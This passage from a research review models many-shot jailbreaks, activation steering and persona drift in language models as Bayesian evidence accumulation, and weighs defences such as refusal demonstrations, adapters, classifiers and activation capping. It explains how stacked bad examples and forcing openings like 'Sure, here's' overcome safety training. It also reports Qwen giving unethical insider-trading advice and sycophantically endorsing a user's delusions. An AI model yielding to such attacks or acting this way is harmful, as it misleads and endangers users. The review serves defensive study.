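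In Bayesian terms, this training changed the weight of the examples. A plausible reason is that the model learned a new concept, a conversation in which an assistant misbehaves and then answers properly. Further bad examples are just as probable under this concept as under the harmful one, so they no longer help the model tell the two apart. This explanation came after the result, and the experiment covered only one small model and at most 48 examples. But the experiment does show that training can change the slope, even though the earlier methods left it unchanged.

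### Adding evidence for good behaviour

A defender who cannot retrain a model can add examples of good behaviour to the prompt. In the pessimist example, ten gloomy forecasts raise the probability of pessimism to 98%. A cheerful forecast is seven times as likely from someone else as from a pessimist, so adding three divides the odds of pessimism by 343 (7 × 7 × 7) and lowers the probability to 15%. The added examples don't change the prior or the weight of each gloomy forecast.

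In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) base a defence for models that process images and text on this calculation. A defender could lower the prior on a harmful mode, the number of examples or the average evidence per example. They rule out lowering the prior because it requires retraining, and limiting the number of examples because it would prevent harmless learning from them. Adding eight harmless examples to every prompt lowered the average evidence but also made the models less useful, with average benchmark scores falling from 79.1 to 76.8 for Qwen3-VL-30B and from 59.2 to 56.1 for the 2-billion-parameter version. Their final method therefore uses a separate detector and adds the examples only when the risk is uncertain. It leaves clearly harmless prompts unchanged and refuses clearly harmful ones.

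As evidence for two modes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. But the states came from prompts with different sets of examples, which could produce separate clusters whether or not the model does Bayesian inference. They also report that the fitted curve predicted results in settings not used for the fit. This is better evidence, although other accumulating processes would produce the same curve.

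Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, use much less counter-evidence, adding one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. They report that this greatly reduced jailbreaks in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with little effect on the models' general abilities.

It is surprising that one refusal can offset so many bad examples. If each of 100 bad examples triples the odds of bad behaviour, the refusal would have to be 3¹⁰⁰ times as likely under good behaviour as under bad to offset them. The ratio needed would be much smaller if the model discounted older evidence. With the γ of 0.88 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's coin forecasts, the examples in a long prompt together count as at most about eight, and the refusal counts in full because it comes last. Moving the refusal to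 the beginning of the prompt would help to test this explanation.

Chen and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which the examples act like fine-tuning on harmful data and the refusal acts as a large correction. They found that the internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily towards that of harmless requests as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, but accumulating log odds could produce the same movement. Their derivation also defines the changed representation as the result of a gradient step, so it assumes the equivalence it is meant to prove. And it averages the gradients over the examples instead of adding them, so the shift should not keep growing with more examples of the same kind unless the step size also grows.

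### When the length of the prompt matters

All these calculations assume that neutral text carries no evidence and so leaves the odds unchanged. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length mattered more than the content of the examples, which is hard to explain by evidence accumulation alone. Some of the loss of safety in long prompts may come from models generally handling them less well. If so, lowering the weight of bad examples would not be a complete defence.

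In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put increasing amounts of text from old books between safety instructions in the system prompt and a harmful request. The instructions became less effective as the text grew longer, and eventually the model did worse than it did with the same text and no instructions. Discounting older evidence could explain why the benefit faded, but not why the instructions eventually made the model do worse.

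Lowet and Kurzeja's alternative acts on every token. They trained one small set of additional parameters on stories and conversations that illustrate good values, and another on similar texts without that content. Subtracting the second set from the first gives an adapter that slightly changes either the model's weights or its activations as it runs. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, these adapters stayed effective at every context length tested. They raised the rate of successful defence against attacks spread over several turns by about 30 percentage points. They also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the model somewhat worse at coding and using tools.

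The adapters could be changing the prior, the weight of examples or both. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats activation steering as a change in the prior, but an adapter that acts on every token could also change how the model interprets each example. To find out, researchers would need to measure harmful behaviour across many example counts, with and without the adapter.

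### What developers report

Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the 2024 study, reports that fine-tuning raised the number of examples needed without changing the scaling law, while modifying the prompt cut the success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. Published tests of later models suggest that ordinary safety training did not remove the problem. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model acted on about 25% of requests for harmful advice in one many-shot test, almost the same rate as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. A success rate from one test cannot show whether the prior or the weight of examples had changed, because changes in the two can cancel out.

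Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists multi-turn tests of harmful requests but no many-shot test. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in these multi-turn tests. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. In the Bayesian account, those instructions would be evidence for good behaviour placed before the user's text.

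The Opus 4 card states that Anthropic's protections against the most serious risks involve safeguards separate from the model. Anthropic describes using one such safeguard with Claude Fable 5, in which other AI systems, called classifiers, detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Classifiers do not change the prior or the weight of the examples in the prompt, so they can block a response even when those examples have overcome the model's safety training.

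## Predicting the point at which behaviour changes, with examples and activation steering combined

Researchers have to vary the number of examples and the intervention together to tell a lower prior from a lower weight per example. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues did this with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They fitted a single formula to the effects of both examples and steering. It predicts how many examples it takes for a target behaviour to become more likely than not, and how far a given amount of steering moves that transition point.

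### Steering by difference of means

At each layer, a transformer represents each token in the prompt as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations without changing the prompt or the model's weights.

The usual way to find a vector is difference of means. Researchers collect one set of prompts that show the target behaviour and another set that show its opposite. They record the activations h at the last token of each prompt, in one layer, and subtract the average of the second set from the average of the first:

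$$d=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h(x)$$

If each token had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (0, 1) from an average of (2, 1) would give the vector (2, 0). Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. To steer, researchers replace h with h + m·d, where m is the steering strength. A negative m pushes the model away from the behaviour.

### Adding steering to the log odds

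The formula starts from Bayes' rule with two concepts, the target persona and everything else. Let b be the log prior odds on the persona. If every example carried the same evidence γ, then N examples would add γN to b.

Bigelow and colleagues replace N with N^(1−α), which grows more slowly, because of the power law that Anil and colleagues had found. If the model's loss on the nth example is about A·n^(−α), the total loss over the first N examples is roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues assume that the total evidence grows in the same way, as γN^(1−α), so the exponent α sets the evidence discount. If α is 0.5, N examples count as √N, so four count as two and a hundred count as ten.

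For steering, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. A weighted sum w·h, plus a constant, then gives the log odds on the concept. Adding m·d to the activations raises that sum by m(w·d), whatever the prompt contains. With a standing for w·d, the full formula is

$$\log\text{ odds}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

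Setting the log odds to zero gives the transition point:

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If a·m + b is positive, the behaviour is more likely than not even without examples. Bigelow and colleagues call a·m a change in the prior because it does not depend on the prompt. They also treat the probability of the behaviour as equal to the probability of the concept. This works for a persona that always gives its characteristic answer, but not for the pessimist described earlier, who writes a cheerful forecast 10% of the time.

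### The pessimist with discounted evidence

The prior odds on habitual pessimism were 1 to 999, and each gloomy forecast tripled the odds, so b is −6.9 and γ is ln 3. The table shows how many such forecasts it takes to make pessimism more likely than not, with no discount and with α = 0.5.

| Change to the starting odds | No discount | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 40 |
| Steering multiplies them by 9 | 5 | 19 |
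| Steering divides them by 9 | 9 | 69 |
| Training cuts them a thousandfold | 13 | 159 |

The last row qualifies an earlier conclusion. Without a discount, a thousandfold cut in the prior added only six examples to the number needed to change the behaviour. With α = 0.5, that number grows with the square of the starting deficit in log odds, so the same cut adds about 120. Safety training that changes only the prior would then protect a model better than the calculation without a discount suggests, although a long enough prompt would still overcome it.

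The discount also makes the change more gradual. The probability of pessimism rises from 10% to 90% between about 18 and 69 forecasts, compared with about four and eight without the discount. Bigelow and colleagues warn that small changes in examples or steering can cause sudden shifts in behaviour. With a strong discount, the shift looks sudden on a logarithmic axis, but a user who adds one example at a time would see the behaviour change gradually.

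The predicted transition point depends heavily on α. With γ unchanged, a prediction of 40 examples becomes 22 if α is 0.4 and 100 if it is 0.6. In a real fit, an error in γ could partly offset an error in α, but only within the range of prompts used for the fit.

### The experiment

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions. Three cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so a general tendency to say yes would not count as adopting the persona.

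The examples were earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. The researchers tested 25 example counts from 0 to 128 and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random final question, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They steered only at the layer where steering worked best, which was layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B.

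They then fitted the four parameters separately for each persona and model, using strengths between −3 and 3. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicted the behaviour there. These are the correlations between predicted and observed values:

| Model and task | Behaviour | Transition point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
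| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | – |
| Traits that models readily show, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | – |
| Financial news with swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

The 70-billion-parameter model began to match the personas after a few examples, often sooner than the small models did. Matching swapped labels took many more examples than personas did.

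### How demanding the test was

These correlations are high, but the predictions were for strengths between those already in the fit, and most strengths were only 0.1 apart. The fit also included every example count, so the test did not check whether the formula could predict results for long prompts from short ones, or for one persona from another. Correlation can also be high when predictions are inaccurate, because predictions that were all ten percentage points too low would still correlate perfectly with the observations.

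The formula predicts that steering shifts the whole curve by the same amount in log odds at every example count, because steering changes only the starting odds. This prediction could easily have been wrong. If steering instead changed the weight of each example in proportion to m, a vector that lowered the transition point from 40 to 19 in the pessimist example would raise it to about 139 when reversed, compared with 69 if it changed the starting odds. The formula predicts transition points accurately across many steering strengths, which favours a shift in the starting odds, although a direct comparison of the two versions would be stronger evidence.

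The formula is a logistic regression with two inputs, m and N^(1−α). As with Arora and colleagues' scaling law, other additive processes would give the same curves. The case for a Bayesian reading therefore depends on whether the discount and the steering term behave as Bayes' rule predicts.

### Where the discount comes from

Bayes' rule with independent examples has no discount. Bigelow and colleagues added it because the power law describes how models behave, so their formula assumes part of what a Bayesian account ought to explain. The power law and the formula also give different predictions for long prompts. With α = 0.5, the power law predicts that going from 100 to 400 examples halves the loss, while the formula, with the pessimist's numbers, predicts that the loss falls by a factor of more than 50,000. If the formula is right, the power law can't hold everywhere, though it may hold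 over the range where the researchers fitted the curve.

A Bayesian could still justify a discount if the examples overlap. The hundredth statement about manipulating people adds little information to the first 99. If overlap explains the discount, α should be lower when the examples are varied and higher when they are near-copies. An experiment could test this by fitting α separately to varied and repetitive prompts for the same persona.

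Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer a mechanical reason for diminishing returns from adding examples. They traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label sentences after seeing examples with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the token for its label. Later heads compare those classes with the class of the new sentence and copy the labels that match. Each later head gives the matching examples a nearly fixed total amount of attention, so each example gets a smaller share as their number grows. One head gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine.

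This mechanism needs no prior or likelihood, but it predicts that the effect of adding examples fades too quickly. If total attention to the matching examples hardly grows, further examples should soon add almost nothing, whereas in the formula the evidence grows without limit. Gao and Gao studied prompts with at most 18 examples, so other mechanisms may matter in longer prompts.

They also found an abrupt change with a different cause. Qwen3 4B, one of the models, retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Much of the early jump comes from a signal that detects when any label has appeared twice and then lets the later heads read the examples. Someone who fitted a curve to accuracy alone could mistake this switch for evidence passing a threshold.

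Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a law that also discounts the prior. They first measured the probability a model assigned to each possible answer to a problem such as 4 × 28 + 15. Then they told the model that a source, such as a calculator, had reported a particular answer, which was often wrong. Under their law, the final log odds are the original log odds multiplied by a weight, plus a boost for the reported answer. Bayes' rule requires a weight of one. In nine models, the weight for arithmetic problems was between 0.20 and 0.65.

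With a weight of 0.5, prior odds of 1 to 999 would act like odds of about 1 to 32. Similarly, if steering multiplied the prior odds by nine, its effect would shrink to a factor of three once evidence arrived. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues does not allow for this shrinkage. The two results may be compatible, because a single report from a calculator is different from a series of examples, but nobody has shown that priors keep their full weight in both cases.

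### Whether steering changes a prior

The S-shaped response to steering strength can arise without beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive it for a simplified model in which the log odds between possible next tokens are a weighted sum of the activations. Adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations changes those log odds in proportion to the multiple, so the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. They tested 12 concepts, such as joy and evil, across eleven language models, and the curves were mostly S-shaped.

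A steering vector might change the model's belief about which persona it should adopt, or it might only make the persona's answers more likely at the output. These effects look the same on questions where the persona's answer is nearly certain, but a less consistent persona would let us tell them apart. If pessimists write gloomy forecasts 90% of the time, for example, no change in the prior on pessimism can raise the probability of a gloomy forecast above 90%, whereas a vector that acted on the output could raise it to 99%.

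Some evidence supports the idea that models hold a belief that steering can alter. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear read-outs recovered the correct posterior over hidden states, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers altered the activations along the directions they had found, the models predicted about as well as before, while control changes worsened predictions much more.

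But these read-outs recover probabilities, and the formula requires log odds to be linear in the activations. Near 50%, it is hard to tell whether the probability or the log odds is linear. At a probability of 1%, a step that always added one to the log odds would raise the probability to 2.7%, whereas a step that always added the same amount of probability could raise it to 20% or more. Linear read-outs therefore support the idea that beliefs are represented as directions, but they don't confirm that log odds are linear in the activations, as the derivation assumes.

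Li and colleagues found evidence against treating steering as a change in the prior. They built a vector from the difference between records of coin tosses with 75% and 25% heads, and added it only once, at the end of a record. This changed the models' forecasts as a real difference in the record would. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 24% in Qwen3 8B, whereas 42% and 43% of the effect of a real difference remained. A neutral passage of the same length left the vector's effect in place, so the new evidence had undone it. The vector also barely changed these two models' stated estimates of the coin's bias, although a change in one underlying belief should affect both the forecasts and the estimates.

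The result was different in Qwen3.8 27B. In that model, 40% of the effect remained, compared with 29% for a real record, and the estimate also moved. Three of every four layers in the model use a running memory instead of ordinary attention, which may explain the difference, but the model is also larger and newer.

Bigelow and colleagues kept their steering vector in place throughout. Li and colleagues describe such a vector as an offset in the log odds that evidence does not remove. A Bayesian prior acts the same way when there are only two concepts. When the unknown is a coin's bias, however, a prior influences the forecast less as tosses accumulate, so a permanent offset would not be a prior in that case.

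Steering can also affect how a model uses its examples. When Gao and Gao added the repeated-label signal to prompts in which no label repeated, the later heads shifted attention from the start of the prompt towards the matching labels. Such a vector would change the weight of the evidence as well as the starting odds. Conversely, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering whose strength varies from token to token, which a constant a·m cannot represent.

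Bigelow and colleagues found, but could not explain, that adding just one example to the prompts used to compute a steering vector sharply changed its direction. If examples and steering move the same belief, a vector computed from prompts that already contain examples should point in much the same direction as one computed from a single question. After the researchers scaled the vectors to equal length, those computed with examples also had a weaker effect.

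### The same curve on a different task

*Belief or Circuitry?* applied the formula for the transition point to Llama 3.1 8B without steering. The prompts were random walks through 16 words, arranged in a four-by-four grid for some walks and a ring for others. Each word could be followed only by one of its neighbours. The grid takes 96 bits to describe and the ring takes 64. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which the paper interprets as a preference for simpler structures. But the paper compared only two networks, so any other difference between them could explain the lower prior equally well.

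As the share of ring walks rose, the model needed a longer prompt to learn the grid. The paper presents this as evidence against simple copying of earlier transitions. But a prompt in which half the text comes from the ring contains half as much evidence about the grid as a prompt of the same length drawn only from the grid, so a copying mechanism would also need a longer prompt.

The paper's interventions are more informative. Replacing late-layer activations from a ring prompt with those from a grid prompt made the model favour the grid's connections, including some that never appeared in the ring prompt and so could not have been copied from it. Adding a grid-minus-ring vector had about 45% of the effect of switching prompts, while random vectors had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the model both infers structure and copies recent transitions.

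### Strong steering and resistant models

The formula holds only for moderate steering. At large strengths in either direction, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis suggests that this happens because transformers rescale their activations before producing an output, so a large enough vector outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. A model that gives every question the same probability of "Yes" will match the persona half the time on average, because half of the persona's answers are "Yes" and half are "No".

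Even mild steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the loss rises with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small, and their experiments showed the same U-shaped curve. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that stronger steering made the target concept more prominent but, past a certain strength, made the text less fluent and the model worse at following instructions.

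Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. In the models that did respond, it usually worked at only one or a few layers. Phi-4-mini may represent the personas in a nonlinear way or not at all, or the method may have failed to find the right vector. Setting a to zero lets the formula describe such a model, but the formula cannot predict which models steering will not affect.

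### Averages and individual prompts

The derivation implies that steering adds the same amount to the log odds for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula only to averages over 100 prompts, and they acknowledge that it describes averages better than the raw data. Suppose a vector raises the probability of an answer from 20% to 60% on half of the prompts and lowers it to 10% on the other half. The average rises to 35%, even though steering lowered the probability on half of the prompts.

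Something like this happens in practice. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found several datasets in which steering produced the opposite of the intended behaviour for almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of prompt for computing the vectors. All seven produced the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite.

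*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) helps to predict where steering will work. Before averaging, each pair of opposite prompts gives its own difference in activations. Across 36 behaviours from the collection that also supplied the five persona datasets, steering was more effective when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two behaviours were well separated. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The linear assumption behind a·m therefore holds for some behaviours but not others, and researchers can check it before relying on the formula.

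### More than two concepts

A two-concept formula groups all alternatives to the target persona together. This is harmless when the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No". But in open conversation, steering away from narcissism could lead to modesty, hostility or incoherence, and the formula would not distinguish them.

The derivation also assumes that the directions for different concepts barely overlap. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks several concepts at once as a model reads a story, found that steering towards sadness also changed the model's belief in anger. A version of the derivation for many concepts would need a separate steering coefficient for each concept that a vector affects.

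More examples do not always help. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a few examples often brought most of the improvement for broad targets. For narrow targets, using up to 16 examples usually helped less and sometimes made results worse, possibly because the language model picked up accidental features of the examples. With a positive γ, the formula can predict only improvement. A Bayesian model with more concepts could treat those accidental features as evidence for a concept the user did not intend, but researchers would have to specify that concept in advance to predict when extra examples will make results worse.

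## Whether persona drift in long conversations is belief updating

In the experiments on personas described so far, researchers wrote the examples in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the prompt grows with every turn, and the model writes a large part of it. Over many turns, some models stop following their instructions, adopt the user's opinions or take on a character very different from the assistant their developers trained. Researchers call this persona drift. In the Bayesian account, the assistant's character is a latent concept, each turn is evidence about it, and drift is a change in the posterior.

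### The assistant as an inferred character

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model has to infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote a text in order to predict the rest of it. Suppose a text opens with evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model must predict what else an author with this belief would think, even though hardly anyone in the training data holds it.

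Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author without giving the author's type. He trained an LSTM on these articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A linear probe of the network's state early in an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. Otherwise, it started each article with no author type and acquired one as it wrote.

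In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this view to current assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. They are unsure how complete this account is and think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning on further evidence.

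The model's own words can also count as evidence. Some jailbreaks use near-nonsense strings chosen to make the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". Marks and colleagues explain that after such an opening, the most probable continuation is one in which the Assistant complies.

### What happens when a model conditions on its own replies

Suppose a model assigns persona A a probability of 0.9 and persona B a probability of 0.1. A replies curtly 10% of the time and B 50% of the time, so the first reply has a 14% chance of being curt. A curt reply would raise the probability of B to 0.357, and a polite one would lower it to 0.058. Weighted by the chance of each reply, these two probabilities still average 0.1, as Bayes' rule requires for any fixed hypothesis.

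The average also stays at 0.1 after every later reply, but individual runs move away from it. A run that leans towards B produces more curt replies, which push it further towards B. In nearly every run, the probability of one persona ends up close to 1. Because the average stays at 0.1, a tenth of the runs must settle on B, as if someone had drawn the persona at random before the first reply. In Andreas's encyclopedia, each type of author likewise accounted for about a third of the network's articles.

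| Replies so far | Average probability of B | Runs in which B is more probable than A | Chance that the next reply is curt, averaged over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 14% |

A researcher could easily mistake this for drift. In the third column, the share of conversations counted as "turned" rises from zero to a tenth, although the model was no more likely to be curt at the end than at the beginning.

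If the average itself moves in one direction, there must be another cause. Three possible causes are compatible with a model that updates correctly:

- **Evidence from the user.** The model does not generate the user's messages, so they can push every run the same way. If each message is twice as likely in a conversation with B, four of them raise the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.64.
- **An expectation that characters change.** If a model has learned that a helpful character has a 2% chance of turning at each reply, a third of the runs will have turned after 20 replies.
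- **Altered sampling.** Developers often make a model favour its likelier options. If they square the probabilities and rescale them, the chance of a curt first reply falls from 14% to 2.6%, and the average probability of B after that reply is 0.07. This strengthens whichever persona was already producing the likelier replies, so it is a poor explanation for drift away from a well-behaved assistant.

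A model may also drift because it is not updating correctly. It may give too little weight to early text, or post-training may have taught it to agree with the user.

### The Waluigi argument

The 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* uses persona inference to argue that assistants tend to turn bad. It calls the well-behaved character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi", after two video-game characters. It first claims that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Rules often appear in texts where someone breaks them, stories pair heroes with villains, and once a text has specified a character in detail, reversing it takes little extra information. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, expresses doubt that this holds for simple traits when the training data already contain both the trait and its opposite.

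The essay's second claim is that a long enough conversation will end with the waluigi. A waluigi may be pretending, so it can say anything a luigi would say, as well as things a luigi never would. Good lines therefore fit both characters, but a single bad line rules out the luigi.

This conclusion does not follow. A comment below the essay gives a counterexample. Suppose a luigi always outputs A, a waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and each has a prior probability of 50%. An A raises the luigi's probability to two-thirds, and a B lowers it to zero. The fall is three times as large as the rise, but an A is three times as likely as a B, so the luigi's expected probability stays at one-half. B eventually appears in half of the runs, matching the waluigi's prior. If that prior were one in a thousand, only one run in a thousand would ever produce a B.

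The essay's author accepted that the mathematics was probably right, but suggested that the remaining waluigis would be those that behave perfectly until something triggers them. Good replies would then not lower the waluigi's probability, but they wouldn't raise it either. Without triggers from the user, the share of runs in which the model turns into a waluigi still could not exceed the prior. The same reasoning applies to the essay's suggestion that training on human ratings may make matters worse. If both characters give the same answers during training, those answers don't change the odds between them.

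Other commenters defended the conclusion by pointing out that models have limited memory. Suppose a model reads only its last ten replies, and a waluigi that has once output B keeps doing so. Ten As raise the odds on the luigi to 1024 to 1, but further As cannot raise them. Each new reply then has about a one in 2,050 chance of being a B, so every run eventually turns into the waluigi. If the model reads its last 100 replies, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰. Limited memory therefore matters only if the window is short or the model heavily discounts older text. With the discount that Gupta and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's coin forecasts, the chance would be roughly one in 650 per reply, though a value fitted to coin tosses may not apply to conversations.

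The argument would also work if models expected characters to turn bad more often than good. One commenter thinks stories have this imbalance, and Marks and colleagues discuss a model that in effect writes a story in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupted. One-way drift would then be correct Bayesian prediction, but researchers would have to measure the imbalance to know how much drift to expect. The essay cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again, but these are weak evidence because people are more likely to share conversations that went wrong.

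### Instructions that lose their effect

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be joyful. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a test question, and a short program scored whether the answer followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

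The researchers suspected that the model was paying less attention to its system prompt. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They acknowledged that this shows only that the two declines occur together.

A Bayesian can explain why the model adopted its partner's instruction. Speakers in real dialogues often share a language and a tone, so a joyful partner is evidence of a joyful conversation. It is harder to explain why the model lost its own instruction. If it was told to speak French, each reply in French is further evidence that this speaker uses French, and reading its own replies should not, on average, make a Bayesian model less sure of that. The model also drifted when its partner had no system prompt, so the partner's ordinary messages would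 have to count as evidence against the instruction. This is plausible when the instruction is to speak French and the partner writes in English, but less so when the instruction is to remember certain facts. Fading attention is a simpler explanation of these results.

The researchers also tested ways to reduce the drift. One was to repeat the system prompt before the user's messages. Another, called split-softmax, raises the share of attention on the system prompt from π to πᵏ, where k is less than one. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Both methods made the model follow its instruction for longer but somewhat lowered its accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Repetition worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation, but worse early on.

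A Bayesian should learn little from an exact copy of an instruction, except that the instruction still applies. The success of repetition therefore suggests that the model had come to give the original less weight. Split-softmax is less informative, because extra attention to an instruction would probably strengthen its effect whatever had weakened it.

### Conversations that move a model away from the Assistant

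In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for persona drift in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and subtracted its mean activation in these roles from its mean activation in its default character. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The position of a reply's activations along this axis measures how Assistant-like the model is at that point in the conversation.

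They also steered two base models along this direction, and the models then described themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. This supports the claim that post-training selects and refines a character that pretraining already made available.

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for practical help kept them close to the persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that they describe their inner experience moved them away. The pattern was the same for all three models and all three simulated users. It fits the idea that evidence from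 the user's turns causes the drift, since self-conditioning alone would leave the models' average position unchanged.

But Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, so the drift does not look like the slow accumulation of evidence. The content of that message predicted the position of the model's next reply well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). If each message added evidence to an existing belief, we would expect it to predict the change better than the position.

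This result does not rule out a role for the earlier conversation. Conversations tend to stay on one subject, so a message late in a therapy session also reflects what came before it. Researchers could test for the earlier conversation's effect with a fixed question, as Li, Liu and colleagues did. They could ask the same neutral question after one, five and fifteen turns and compare the positions of the replies. Any difference would have to come from the earlier conversation.

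Models can also drift back. In one example, a user told Qwen to play a broker who trades on inside information, and it moved far from the Assistant persona, giving unethical advice. It moved back after the user asked several practical questions. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. This contradicts the essay's claim that bad behaviour permanently rules out the good character. Bayesian updating could explain the return if no single reply is conclusive evidence or if characters can change, but a model that mainly follows the latest messages would also return.

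Distance from the Assistant is only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, and models complied more often as the demon, a difference that a two-concept formula would miss.

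### Persona change or agreement with the user

In another conversation, a user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern-matcher. Qwen hedged at first but eventually agreed. When the user said their family was worried, Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. Lu and colleagues attribute these replies to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Post-training that rewards pleasing replies could produce this behaviour without any change of persona.

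If the persona has changed, the effects should extend beyond the subject the user wanted agreement on. Lu and colleagues found that assigning a role had such an effect, changing how models responded to an unrelated harmful request. To test for this in gradual drift, researchers could add the same harmful request to two sets of conversations, one where the user insists that the model is conscious and one where the user insists that it is only a tool. If the model is merely agreeing with the user, it should refuse equally often in both.

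To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum position τ along the Assistant Axis v:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here ⟨h,v⟩ is the current position of the activations h along v, where v has length one. If the minimum is 2, a position of −1 becomes 2, while a position of 5 stays at 5. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with capping, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusions.

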